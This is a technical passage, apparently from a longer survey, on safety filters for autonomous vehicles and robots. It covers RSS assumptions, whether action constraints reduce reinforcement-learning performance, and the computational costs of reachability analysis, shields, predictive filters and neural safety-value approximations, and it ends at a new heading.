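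Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same argument about following distance. A car that had to guarantee it would never hit the one in front would always have to assume it was following a race car. In the motorway example with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², raising the lead car's assumed braking from 8 to 12 m/s² increases the following distance from 39 m to 58 m. Weast prefers assumptions about what is "reasonable and foreseeable", which can vary from country to country. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. That seems right, because a manufacturer that chose its own could shorten its customers' journeys by exposing everyone nearby to more risk.

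Any assumed value can be wrong. Suppose the follower keeps exactly 39 m behind the lead car, which brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, perhaps because a child has run into the road. The lead car's stopping distance is then 11 m shorter than the formula allows for. If the follower brakes at its guaranteed 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 42 km/h. It could avoid the crash by braking at 7 m/s², and the fifth rule of RSS requires it to try, but the proof does not guarantee that its tyres can brake that hard.

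Hasuo explains that under RSS, liability for a crash falls only on whoever broke the rules. Events outside the model, such as a comet stopping the car in front, are nobody's fault. This clearly limits manufacturers' liability, which Hasuo considers important for getting automated cars on to the road. But the lead driver who braked for the child did nothing wrong either, so the people in that car could be injured with nobody to blame. A court may also disagree with the model, since most US states presume that the driver behind was negligent in a rear-end collision.

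Whatever a court decides, the people in both cars bear the physical risk, and most of them had no say in the parameters. The risk is greatest while automated cars share the road with human drivers. If every road user keeps to the assumptions and responds as RSS requires, driving decisions cause no crashes. But Qi (2024) argues in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone cannot guarantee safety in mixed traffic.

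The choice is hardest when the other person is a pedestrian. Koopman and colleagues consider a street lined with parked cars, any of which might hide a child. If a child could step out 5 m ahead, a car with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 8 m/s² must drive at no more than 21 km/h to stop in time. Under the assumption that a child will appear at least 15 m ahead, it can drive at 43 km/h. Koopman and colleagues suggest varying the assumption with the evidence, so that the car drives faster in the middle of the night, more slowly when children are nearby, and very slowly once a ball has rolled into the street. A child who runs out without such a sign would still be at risk.

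A robot that relies on people to make room similarly risks hitting anyone who has not noticed it or cannot move aside. In the cafeteria, the operator had an emergency stop for such cases.

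## Whether restricting actions must lower performance

A filter that keeps a car far behind the traffic or stops a robot in a crowd delays its users. Many researchers conclude more broadly that enforcing safety always lowers performance. According to Oh and colleagues, the common understanding in reinforcement learning is that hard constraints disturb training and limit the finished system's performance. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that arrives earlier if it drives faster, though collisions are then harder to avoid.

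### Three claims in one belief

The belief that restricting actions must lower performance combines three claims. The first is that the best safe behaviour scores lower than the best unrestricted behaviour. The second is that a filter reduces reward further, so even a perfectly trained system falls short of the best safe behaviour. The third is that a filter makes learning slower or less reliable.

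Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections starts at rest 36 m from the wall and has to deliver a parcel to a hatch in the wall as fast as possible. It can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 6 m/s².

| Rule enforced (d = distance, v = speed) | Fastest approach | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accelerate all the way | 4.9 s, hitting the wall at 14.7 m/s |
| Maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/12 | Accelerate to 12 m/s, then brake at 6 m/s² | 6.0 s |
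| Gentle fallback of 2 m/s², d ≥ v²/4 | Accelerate to 9.3 m/s, then brake at 2 m/s² | 7.7 s |
| Two-second rule, d ≥ 2v | Accelerate to 9.9 m/s, then brake ever more gently | Never arrives; still 10 cm away after 13.9 s |

Every controller that avoids the wall takes at least 1.1 s longer than the one that crashes, with or without a filter. This counts as a loss of performance only because the score measures time and ignores the crash. The filter causes a further 1.7 s of delay when it uses the gentle fallback. The table lists the best approach under each rule but doesn't show how long a learner would need to find it.

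The best safe behaviour cannot outperform the best unrestricted behaviour, because an unrestricted controller can do everything a safe one can. The two perform equally well if the best unrestricted behaviour is already safe, as it usually is when the task is to balance a pole.

### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce reward by more than the requirement itself does. In their setting, a system in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor β below 1. The value V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the system can expect from state s onwards.

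Oh and colleagues first show that a policy meets the hard requirement from everywhere in the maximal safe set only if it always takes safe actions, which keep the system in that set. Limiting the system to safe actions therefore excludes no safe policy, and the best safe policy satisfies

> V(s) = max over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + β × expected V(s′)].

They then define a filtered problem. The learner may propose any action, and the filter converts the proposal a into an action φ(s, a), which the system carries out. The learner receives the resulting reward and next state but no information about the filter, which is simply part of its environment, like friction. The best policy in this problem satisfies

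> V(s) = max over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + β × expected V(s′)],

where s′ now results from φ(s, a).

A perfect filter outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the filtered learner can execute exactly the actions allowed to the best safe policy. Both equations therefore maximize over the same executed actions, which makes them the same equation. Because β is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the highest achievable total is the same in both problems.

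For example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s, 12.9 m from the wall, with a control cycle of 0.1 s. The only safe actions are to brake at about 1.5 m/s² or harder. The learner can propose anything from full braking, at 6 m/s², to full acceleration. If the filter picks the closest safe action, it replaces any proposal to brake less hard, coast or accelerate with braking at about 1.5 m/s². The vehicle therefore always brakes at between 1.5 and 6 m/s², and the learner can get any value in that range by proposing it.

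In deployment, the engineer runs the trained policy through the same filter, so the system takes the same actions and earns the same reward as in training. If training brought the total reward within some small amount of the best possible with the filter, the deployed system's total is within the same amount of the best safe policy's. This result holds whether the filter replaces an unsafe action with full braking, the closest safe action or any other safe action, because the best policy can propose the best safe action itself.

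### What the proof assumes

Some of the theorem's assumptions are mild, such as that rewards are bounded and that training starts inside the safe set. A stronger assumption is that the environment follows the same rules throughout, which would fail if other drivers learned to cut in front of a cautious car. The learning algorithm must also converge when applied to ordinary problems. Researchers have proved that some basic algorithms do, under suitable conditions on exploration. But Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, point out that learners rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous, as they are for most robots. The theorem describes the end result of training and gives no limit on how long training takes.

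The filter also has to stay in place after training. At 12.9 m from the wall, a learner may have learned to propose full acceleration, because the filter always turned that into braking. If an engineer then removed the filter, the vehicle would hit the wall.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter is perfect. A filter with the gentle fallback outputs only safe actions, but it also changes many proposals that were already safe. When the vehicle reaches 9.3 m/s, 21.6 m from the wall, this filter makes it brake, although full acceleration would be safe for another 0.9 s. The maximum in the filtered equation is then taken over fewer actions than in the equation for the best safe policy, and the two solutions differ. The learner converges to 7.7 s instead of 6.0 s, and more training does not help because the filter always blocks the faster approach. Under the two-second rule, even an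 optimal learner never delivers the parcel.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. A small car with two driven wheels had to stay inside a square wall. In one task it had to drive to a fixed goal without touching four pillars, and in the other it had to follow the edge of a circle as fast as it could. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation.

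The car has at least 40 sensor readings, too many to calculate the maximal safe set exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks to provide a fallback policy and a safety score for each state. They built two filters from these networks. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car can practically stop without a violation. The value-based filter checks only the learned score and applies the fallback if the score is too low.

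They compared the filtered learners with two unfiltered ones, soft actor-critic and constrained policy optimisation. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm, which they also used under the filters. Without a filter, its episodes ended at the first violation, so it lost any reward it might have earned later. Constrained policy optimisation limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five runs with different random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task or 150,000 on the circle task.

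The learner with the rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The one with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On both tasks, the filtered learners' final returns were at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. Constrained policy optimisation did much worse within the training budget and became competitive only after far more steps.

On the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and scored clearly higher than the others. An unfiltered car can drive the same path, so soft actor-critic must have settled on a worse policy than the best one available to it. Oh and colleagues suggest that attempts to drive faster often ended at the wall, and that the filter replaced these failures with useful experience. The filter made less difference on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

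Results from two simple tasks are enough to refute the claim that filters always lower performance. Neither filter was perfect, so the results also suggest that a good approximation can be enough. But the tasks suit the method. The obstacles are fixed, so a stationary car is always safe and the filter can accept any action after which the car can still stop. On a motorway, stopping may itself be dangerous, and in a crowd the obstacles move. The rollout-based filter also predicted the car's motion with the simulator, whereas a real car would need margins for error. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. Soft actor-critic lost future reward after a violation, so its training also encouraged avoiding the wall, and the comparison therefore doesn't measure how much the requirement itself lowers performance.

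### Why learners still struggle with filters

Earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues found that controllers designed without regard to a filter can keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter repeatedly overrides them and the system chatters at the boundary of the safe set. The theorem covers policies trained with the filter in place, so these findings do not contradict it, but they are a reason not to add the filter after training.

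A filter can also hinder training. At 12 m/s and 12.9 m from the wall, it replaces proposals to hold speed, accelerate gently or accelerate fully with the same braking, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Many algorithms train a network to estimate the value of each action, then improve the policy by following the slope of that estimate. If a range of unsafe proposals has the same value, the slope along that range is zero and can't guide the policy towards the safe actions. In their simulated quadrotor example, a policy that starts among the unsafe actions never reaches the best safe one, even after the filter's correction.

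The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. If the filter executes braking at 1.5 m/s² and the penalty is one point per unit of squared distance, proposing full acceleration loses about 20 points and proposing to hold speed loses about 2, so the learner can reduce the penalty gradually by proposing actions closer to the executed one. In theory the penalty does not lower the best policy's performance, because that policy can propose the executed action directly and lose no points. But many learners vary their actions at random to explore, and they are penalized whenever this takes them past a limit.

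Markgraf and colleagues tested such remedies on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. When the algorithm sampled actions from a learned distribution, the penalty helped greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly on managing a building's energy use, but it slightly reduced performance on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. They also made the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that the learner could calculate how each proposal affected the executed action. They prove that this has the same optimum as treating the filter as part of the environment, but some runs failed to converge until they added a remedy, and the calculations took 3 to 12 times as long.

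How a filter corrects unsafe actions also affects performance. Krasowski and colleagues compared filters on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. One filter replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and another replaced it with the closest safe one. Both enforced the same requirement because they used the same safe set, yet random replacement produced higher average reward. This is probably because the closest safe action is often at the limit of what is allowed. For the vehicle at 12.9 m, braking at 1.5 m/s² leaves only full braking in the next cycle, while a random choice between 1.5 and 6 m/s² usually leaves more options.

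When the researchers added a penalty for interventions, learners with either filter earned higher average rewards than unfiltered learners. Filtered training also converged about as fast as unfiltered training, or faster. This is evidence against the claim that filters slow learning, but both tasks consist of keeping a system near a balance point, where safe behaviour and rewarded behaviour are almost the same.

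*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* provides stronger evidence that restricting actions can lower performance. It compares an abrupt filter, which switches completely to a fallback near the boundary, with a smooth one, which mixes in more of the fallback as the safety margin shrinks. The table shows average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | No filter | Abrupt filter | Smooth filter |
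|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 | 385 | 478 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155 | −124 | −131 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6 | 17.5 | 741 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 602 | 1,881 | 2,015 |

The abrupt filter did worse than no filter only on the cart-pole, where its results also varied widely between runs. On the quadrotor it beat the unfiltered learner, but its return was less than 3% of the smooth filter's. The smooth filter intervenes earlier and had no violations on any task, so safety can't explain the abrupt filter's low return, which comes from the difficulty of learning under sudden overrides.

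A further cart-pole experiment shows when this happens. The fallback always pulled the cart towards the centre of the track, while the task was to balance the pole at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. The learner with the abrupt filter did well when the target was the centre. With the other two targets, the filter's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, the error in the learner's value estimates rose sharply, and progress stalled. The learner with the smooth filter handled all three targets.

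None of these tasks includes traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff trained a motion planner with a filter that computes everywhere other vehicles could go without breaking traffic rules. They report that the filter did not impair the planner's performance on motorway scenarios from real-world data. Assuming that other drivers obey the rules leaves the planner more room to drive, but the safety guarantee then depends on their doing so, and most of the drivers in the German recordings described earlier broke at least one of the rules tested.

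### A filter for racing drivers

A learner can adapt to a filter over thousands of attempts, while a human driver has habits formed without one. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this in which 83 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Racing is a hard test for a filter because fast drivers constantly stay close to the limit. The failure set contained the states in which the car was off the track or touching another car.

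*Safety with Agency*, a project page from the Princeton Safe Robotics Lab, describes a network trained by trial and error in a simulator to score how safe each steering and pedal action was in each state. A conventional last-resort filter left the driver in full control until the car was about to leave the safe set, then took over completely. The lab's human-centred filter used the score as a control barrier function, so its corrections began earlier and were gentler. At a hairpin bend, where inexperienced drivers often brake too late and slide off, it added the missing braking and steering. It also showed drivers how strongly it was changing each control.

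Drivers were safer and more satisfied with the human-centred filter than when driving unassisted, and felt no less comfortable or in control. The filter was also at least as safe as the last-resort filter, and drivers felt more comfortable, more satisfied and more in control with it. These differences were statistically significant. However, nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which may affect how people drive and how they feel about being overruled.

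The last-resort filter is the more permissive of the two because it allows every action until the last moment, yet drivers felt less in control with it. Oh and colleagues' advice to train and deploy with the most permissive filter available therefore suits software better than people. Pilots accept the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which also intervenes at the last moment, but it probably intervenes far less often than a filter would for a racing driver.

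### Where the cost goes

For an engineer who trains a system with its filter in place, the theorem implies that the extra work lies in building the filter rather than in training the system. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the networks behind the filter needed two million training steps, 20 times the number allotted to the goal task. An engineer can reuse a filter for any number of tasks, as long as the machine, its surroundings and the failure set stay the same. But engineers can't build a perfect filter for most machines, and any safe action that an approximate filter forbids may be part of the best policy.

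The theorem also does not rule out errors in the failure set, because it compares the learner only with policies that satisfy the requirement as written. Suppose an engineer who was thinking of passing traffic puts every state within 5 m of the wall into the failure set. A perfect filter then stops the vehicle 5 m from the hatch, and the parcel never arrives. The learner is still optimal by the theorem's standard, so its training results would not reveal the error. If the failure set includes the wall but leaves out people standing in front of it, the best policy still reaches the hatch in 6.0 s, even when someone is in the way.

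## What must be computed, and when

A nearly perfect filter reduces performance only slightly, but it has to be computed. Doing work offline makes each check fast but ties the filter to the obstacles, brakes and rules that the engineers assumed. Any work done online can use the latest information, but it has to finish within the control cycle.

If rain weakens the brakes of the vehicle driving towards the wall, its precomputed condition, a distance of at least v²/12, is no longer valid. Deriving a new one takes one line of algebra here, but for most machines it takes minutes or hours of computing. Engineers can prepare for rain by treating brake strength as another state variable and solving the problem for every value in advance. The check stays fast, but the problem gains a dimension, and extra dimensions greatly increase the computing required.

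| Method | Work before deployment | Work in each control cycle | How the cost grows | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Compute a safety value for every point on a grid of states | Look up the value | Exponentially with the number of state variables | Close to maximal, apart from grid error |
| Shield | Compute the allowed actions in every state of a finite model | Look up the actions | Exponentially with the number of state variables | Maximal for the finite model, which is itself cautious |
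| Simulated fallback | Choose a fallback policy and a small safe set where it ends | Simulate the fallback | In proportion to the length of the simulation | Depends on the fallback |
| Predictive filter | Compute margins and a final safe set | Optimise a short plan | With the length of the plan, and steeply if there are obstacles | Usually higher than with a fixed fallback |
| Set-based trajectory verification | Model what other road users may do | Compute where they could go and compare this with the plan | With the number of road users and time steps | Depends on the assumptions about others |
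| Temporal-logic planning | Translate the rules into constraints | Solve an optimisation with yes-or-no variables | Exponentially with the number of these variables, in the worst case | Allows any plan that meets the rules up to its last step |
| Neural approximation | Train a network to estimate the safety value | Evaluate the network | With the complexity of the value function | Often close to maximal, but may allow unsafe actions |

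### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set itself. It builds on the work of Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Isaacs showed that the yes-or-no question of whether a pursuer catches an evader can be answered by computing how close the pursuer gets when both play as well as possible. Hsu and colleagues explain that safety analysis similarly computes how small the system's margin becomes when the system takes the best actions and meets the worst disturbances.

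Let g(x) be the margin in state x, which is negative inside the failure set. For the vehicle, g is the distance to the wall. The model f gives the next state from the state x, the action u and the disturbance w. With no cycles left, the value of a state is its margin, so V₀(x) = g(x). With n cycles left, it is

> Vₙ(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of Vₙ₋₁(f(x, u, w)) }.

This is the smallest margin that the system will have at any point in the next n cycles.

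Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s, 10 m from the wall, with cycles of 0.1 s and no disturbance. V₀ is 10 m. The best action is full braking, which covers 1.17 m in the first cycle, so V₁ is 8.83 m. V₁₀ is 1 m, V₁₂ is just below zero, and V₂₀ is −2 m. The value then stops changing, because the vehicle would be stationary after 20 cycles of braking. The starting state is therefore unsafe, because the vehicle is 2 m too close to stop in time. If it starts 13 m away, the value settles at +1 m.

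In general, the value for this vehicle settles at the distance minus v²/12, which is the barrier function from the earlier examples. The maximal safe set contains every state where this value is zero or more. If the brakes might deliver anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², the minimum over w occurs at 4 m/s² in every cycle, and the value at 13 m falls to −5 m.

Most systems have no such formula, so software stores the value at every point of a grid and updates all the points until the values stop changing. With 50 points per dimension and 4 bytes per point, the grid for the vehicle's two state variables takes 10 kB. Each further variable multiplies this by 50, so four variables take 25 MB, six take about 62 GB and seven take about 3 TB. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the memory by 64, to 4 TB. Computing time grows in the same way, because every round updates every point. These demands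 limit exact methods to about six dimensions. The grid for a common quadrotor model with twelve state variables would take about a billion terabytes.

Borquez and colleagues used grids for two smaller systems. A simulated blimp with four state variables needed 5.6 million points, and a wheeled robot with three needed 5.1 million, at a resolution of 2 cm and 2°. At 4 bytes per point, each grid takes up about 20 MB. During operation, the simplest filter looks up the stored value for the current state and switches to the best evasive action when that value reaches zero, so it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem. The engineer can also change γ, which sets how early a barrier-type filter intervenes, without recomputing anything, because a smooth value function is a valid barrier for every γ.

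Even these values are only as accurate as the grid spacing allows. In the blimp simulation, two filters that intervened only when the value reached zero let the blimp clip obstacles slightly, because the grid and time steps were too coarse for them to switch at the right moment. Filters that intervened gradually kept the blimp clear of obstacles. A filter built on the maximal safe set still needs a small margin.

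According to Derajić, even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve, and each solution is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles. A robot that discovers obstacles as it moves would therefore need a new solution after every observation.

Some systems have a structure that reduces the computation. If six state variables split into two independent groups of three, two grids totaling 1 MB replace one of 62 GB. Engineers can also describe an obstacle by its position relative to the robot, so one solution works for every obstacle of the same kind. But the filter then has to combine the solutions during operation, and the combination may leave no permissible action, as with separate barriers.

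### Shields and finite models

Computing a shield is similar, but it uses a finite model and gives yes-or-no answers instead of margins. The algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set. It then repeatedly removes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, until nothing changes.

Suppose a toy vehicle moves 0 to 3 cells per step and can change its speed by one before each move. At speed 2 with no free cells before the wall, it crashes even if it slows to 1, so the first round removes that state. At speed 3 with two free cells, slowing to 2 uses up both cells and leads to the state just removed, so the second round removes this state too. The third round removes nothing. The shield then allows every action that leads to a remaining state, so it is as permissive as the model permits.

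To apply this to a real robot, engineers divide its continuous states into cells and assume that an action could lead to any cell the robot might reach. Larger cells make this assumption more cautious, so the shield forbids more actions. Smaller cells take longer to compute. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reports computation times for a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables. On a personal computer, the offline computation took just over three minutes for the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes for the finest, which had about four times as many cells.

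The requirement can also increase the computation needed. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields for models whose states record only position. Checking a speed limit takes two successive positions, an acceleration limit three, and a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, four. With N positions, the work for a jerk limit can grow as N⁴ times the number of actions. Most sequences of four positions are impossible because a vehicle can't jump across the grid, and the software can skip them.

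One method applies the limits in order, considering acceleration only for movements that already satisfy the speed limit. On a MacBook with an M2 processor, it computed a shield for a large grid in 24 seconds, while a method that handled all the limits at once did not finish in the 60 seconds allowed. But when the vehicle had a higher top speed and three of its four limits were looser, every method ran out of time. The strict limits had eliminated almost 90% of the candidates before the later stages, while the looser ones eliminated none. Allowing more actions can therefore make a shield slower to compute.

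### When the specification changes during operation

The robot in the study by Corsi and colleagues operates in surroundings that are not known in advance. It observes only a square region around itself. The coarsest grid divides this region into 20 × 20 = 400 cells. Any combination of these cells may contain obstacles, and each combination is a different safety specification. Preparing a shield for each would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, a number with 121 digits. Computing a new shield whenever the view changes needs no preparation, but it is slow.

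Their dynamic shield lies between these extremes. Offline, the software computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell contained the only obstacle. During operation, it keeps only the actions that the shields for all the blocked cells allow.

An action that every obstacle's shield allows can still make a collision unavoidable. Suppose there is one obstacle ahead on the left and another ahead on the right, with too little space between them for the robot to pass. The shield for the left obstacle allows the robot to drive on because it can still turn right, and the shield for the right obstacle allows it because the robot can still turn left. But driving on leads to a state where every action hits something. The software has to remove such dead ends by running the shield algorithm again. This is faster than starting from scratch because the separate shields have already excluded many actions.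 The result is the same shield that a full recomputation would produce, so the robot loses no permissible actions.

Corsi and colleagues tested each grid on 70 random navigation tasks on the same personal computer. The average update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than recomputing from scratch. They conclude that dynamic shields are practical. However, although their robot model has only three state variables, each of its steps lasts 0.1 s, so an update that takes one second arrives ten steps late.

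A late shield need not cause a collision. Each shield treats everything outside the visible region as an obstacle, so it keeps the robot in an area it has already seen. If the next shield does not cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one, which remains correct because the obstacles do not move. The same argument should apply when the next shield is late, so the delay would restrict the robot's movement but not endanger it. The argument no longer holds once people or vehicles are moving nearby. Even among stationary obstacles, the simulated robot sometimes got stuck.

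### Simulating a fallback online

A filter that simulates its fallback does not need a grid or a new safe set for each new obstacle. Simulating two seconds of braking takes 20 steps with either two or twelve state variables in the model, though each step takes longer with twelve.

Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot in an unmapped but static building. In each cycle, the robot adds newly observed free space to its map, and the filter rejects any action after which the robot could not stop within that space. If the robot starts at rest in known free space, it never hits anything. A robot that can see 15 m ahead and brake at 6 m/s² can travel at up to 12.8 m/s, allowing for one more cycle at that speed before it brakes. If its fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², the limit falls to 7.5 m/s. The engineer's prior choice of fallback therefore still limits the robot's speed, even though the filter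 adapts to the building.

Disturbances make the simulation need more computation, because the filter has to track a set of possible states instead of one. If the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², a vehicle braking from 12 m/s covers between 9 and 10 m in the first second and between 12 and 18 m before it stops. The filter may allow an action only if this whole range ends before the wall. For movement in one direction, the set is an interval described by two numbers. With twelve state variables, its exact shape can be complicated, so software encloses it in a simpler one, which makes the filter somewhat more conservative.

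### Optimising a plan in every cycle

A predictive filter does not need a fixed fallback, because it searches for a new one in each cycle. It plans a sequence of actions u₀, u₁ and so on, with resulting states x₁ to x_H, and solves

> minimise ‖u₀ − u_requested‖², subject to: every planned state avoids the failure set, and x_H lies in a known safe set.

The system carries out only u₀, then plans again. The rest of the plan proves that a safe continuation exists, and the system can follow it if the filter finds no solution in the next cycle. The margins described earlier allow for disturbances, and engineers usually compute them offline.

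The filter can find a swerve where braking alone would fail, so it usually allows more actions than a filter with a single fallback would. But it must solve an optimisation problem, whereas a filter that only brakes can just simulate the braking. A plan of 20 steps with braking and steering has 40 unknowns, which is manageable if the problem is convex, meaning that a blend of any two valid plans is also valid. An obstacle in the road makes the problem non-convex, because a blend of passing on the left and passing on the right may hit the obstacle. The solver can then take much longer, or return a poor plan when a better one exists.

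In *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, Gruber and Althoff combine a small optimisation in each cycle with a safe set computed in advance. They describe each set by its centre and a list of directions in which it extends. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the safe set takes at most 636 numbers, which would fit in 3 kB. The drawbacks are that the set has a restricted shape and that the filter approximates the machine by a linear model, counting the error as a disturbance.

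Gruber and Althoff also deal with a change unrelated to obstacles. The filter learns the range of disturbances from recorded data, and a later measurement can fall outside that range. The guarantee then rests on a false assumption, so the filter widens the range and computes a new safe set. They timed this on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-1185G7 processor and 32 GB of memory, for systems with a control cycle of 0.1 s.

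For the system with three state variables, an update took 57 ms on average. With six state variables, computing the first safe set took 19 seconds and later updates took 145 ms. With twelve, the first set took 40 minutes and updates took 1.01 seconds. Updates for the two larger systems were much faster than the first computation because they only rescaled the original shapes. A comparison method with exponential complexity had not finished the six-variable problem after 24 hours.

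Gruber and Althoff call the updates real-time even for medium-sized problems, although only the smallest system's updates fit within one cycle. But updates are rare. The twelve-variable system needed 20 in 100,000 cycles, or about 20 seconds of updating in nearly three hours. While an update is running, the filter relies on its previous backup controller and has no formal guarantee. The guarantee was already invalid before the update, because the true disturbances had always ranged more widely than the filter assumed.

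### Verifying a planned trajectory in traffic

In traffic, the filter must also predict where other people might go. Set-based online verification, which Christian Pek and colleagues developed for cars, computes the whole area that each road user could occupy at each future moment. The car may follow its planned trajectory only if it avoids all of these areas. The areas grow with the prediction time and soon cover the road, so no long trajectory would pass. The software therefore verifies only a short part of the intended trajectory, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that brings the car to a safe state, such as standing still in its lane.

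Suppose a car at 12 m/s is behind a cyclist who is travelling at 5 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The car's plan is to hold its speed for one second, and its fail-safe trajectory is to brake at 6 m/s² after that, so it would stop after three seconds and 24 m. By then the cyclist could be anywhere from 1.6 to 24 m beyond their present position. If the cyclist is 25 m ahead, the car may proceed. If they are 20 m ahead, they could stop at 21.6 m, so the car must not hold its speed. It can still follow its last verified fail-safe trajectory, or a new one that brakes immediately and stops in 12 m.

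If the software computes each road user's area separately, the work grows in proportion to the number of road users. The areas are smaller if the software assumes, as Wang and Althoff's motion planner does, that people obey traffic rules. In this example, the cyclist's area excludes places the cyclist could reach only by turning round and riding towards the car. If someone breaks an assumed rule, the software has to recompute their area without that rule.

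Engineers can also do some of this work offline. Reachability-based trajectory design, one of the methods that Hsu and colleagues review, starts with a family of possible trajectories and computes in advance how far the robot might stray from each. During operation, the robot rules out any trajectory from which it might be unable to stop without a collision, then picks the best of the rest. This reduces online computation, but the robot can choose only trajectories in the family.

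### Planning under temporal logic

The traffic rules formalised earlier contain "or", "if" and "until", which ordinary optimisation constraints cannot express directly. A planner can handle them by adding variables that are either 0 or 1. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, for example, a car has to be to its left or right, or in front of it or behind it. The planner uses one such variable, b, for each possibility. For the left side, where x is the car's sideways position, the constraint is

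> x ≤ x_left + M(1 − b),

where M is larger than any distance on the road. If b is 1, the car has to be left of the obstacle. If b is 0, the constraint has no effect. A further constraint requires at least one of the four variables to be 1. "Reach the exit within 50 steps" similarly takes 50 variables, one for each step at which the car might arrive.

With three obstacles and 50 steps, and four binary variables for each obstacle at each step, the obstacles alone require 3 × 50 × 4 = 600 variables, which have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers exclude most combinations in large groups without examining them, and many practical problems are easy to solve. But the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and an engineer can't tell from that number how long a particular traffic scene will take.

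This method makes it easy to change the specification. If a traffic light changes or the car enters another country, the software replaces some constraints and solves the problem again. The planner can consider every sequence of steps that satisfies the formula, but it guarantees nothing after the last step, because "always" covers only the planned steps. For example, a plan that ends with the car moving at 12 m/s just before a wall would satisfy the formula. The planner therefore must end each plan in a safe set, as a predictive filter does, and someone has to compute that set beforehand.

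### Neural approximations of the safety value

A neural network can store an approximate safety value in far less memory than a grid. Borquez and colleagues used one for a simulated rocket with six state variables that had to reach its landing pad within a second. The network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and about 530,000 parameters. It takes up 2 MB, while a grid with 50 points per dimension would need 62 GB. Training took about two hours on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. It involved checking at sampled states whether the network's output satisfied the reachability equation, so it did not need values from a grid. During operation, computing an action from the network took less time than running the rocket's ordinary planner.

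Other methods learn from simulated trials. Hsu and colleagues report that when the only signal is whether the system failed, training tends to be slow and the network learns only by experiencing failures. Training on the margin g works better because the network also learns from near misses. If a vehicle stops 10 cm from the wall, the failure signal records only a success, while the margin shows that the starting state was almost unsafe.

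A network trained for one arrangement of obstacles has the same limitation as a grid, so Derajić makes the learned value depend on what the robot currently observes. One network processes each observation and produces the parameters of a second, much smaller network. The controller can then query the small network hundreds of times per second, while the large one runs only when a new observation arrives. Grids can supply training examples only for systems with few state variables. For larger systems, Derajić generates examples by searching through sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking or full acceleration. For many machines the best evasive action is always an extreme one, so the search can skip intermediate actions.

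These methods lose the proof that the filter keeps the system safe. As Derajić notes, a small error near the boundary can change the sign of the value, so that an unsafe state appears safe. An error in the slope can also make the filter apply the wrong correction, even in a state that the network classifies correctly. Testing sampled states doesn't prove that the filter works in the states between them. Derajić's learned correction, described earlier, prevents only the error of treating a detected obstacle as safe.

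Engineers can replace the proof with a statistical statement. Borquez and colleagues tested their network on samples and computed a high-confidence bound on its error. In a simpler case, if an engineer tests 3,000 random states and finds no error, they can be 95% confident that the network is wrong on fewer than about 0.1% of all states. The error rate in operation may be higher, because the states that a machine meets are not a random sample. A controller that keeps pushing against the filter holds the system near the boundary of the safe set, where small errors matter most. Hsu and colleagues add that such guarantees assume that the machine operates in conditions like those in training.

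The filter regains the guarantee if it uses the network only to propose a fallback, and simulates that fallback under all the assumed disturbances before relying on it. But the simulation runs during the control cycle, so it brings back much of the online computation that training had moved offline. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments, it took up to 100 steps per proposed action.

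## Finishing the check before the deadline

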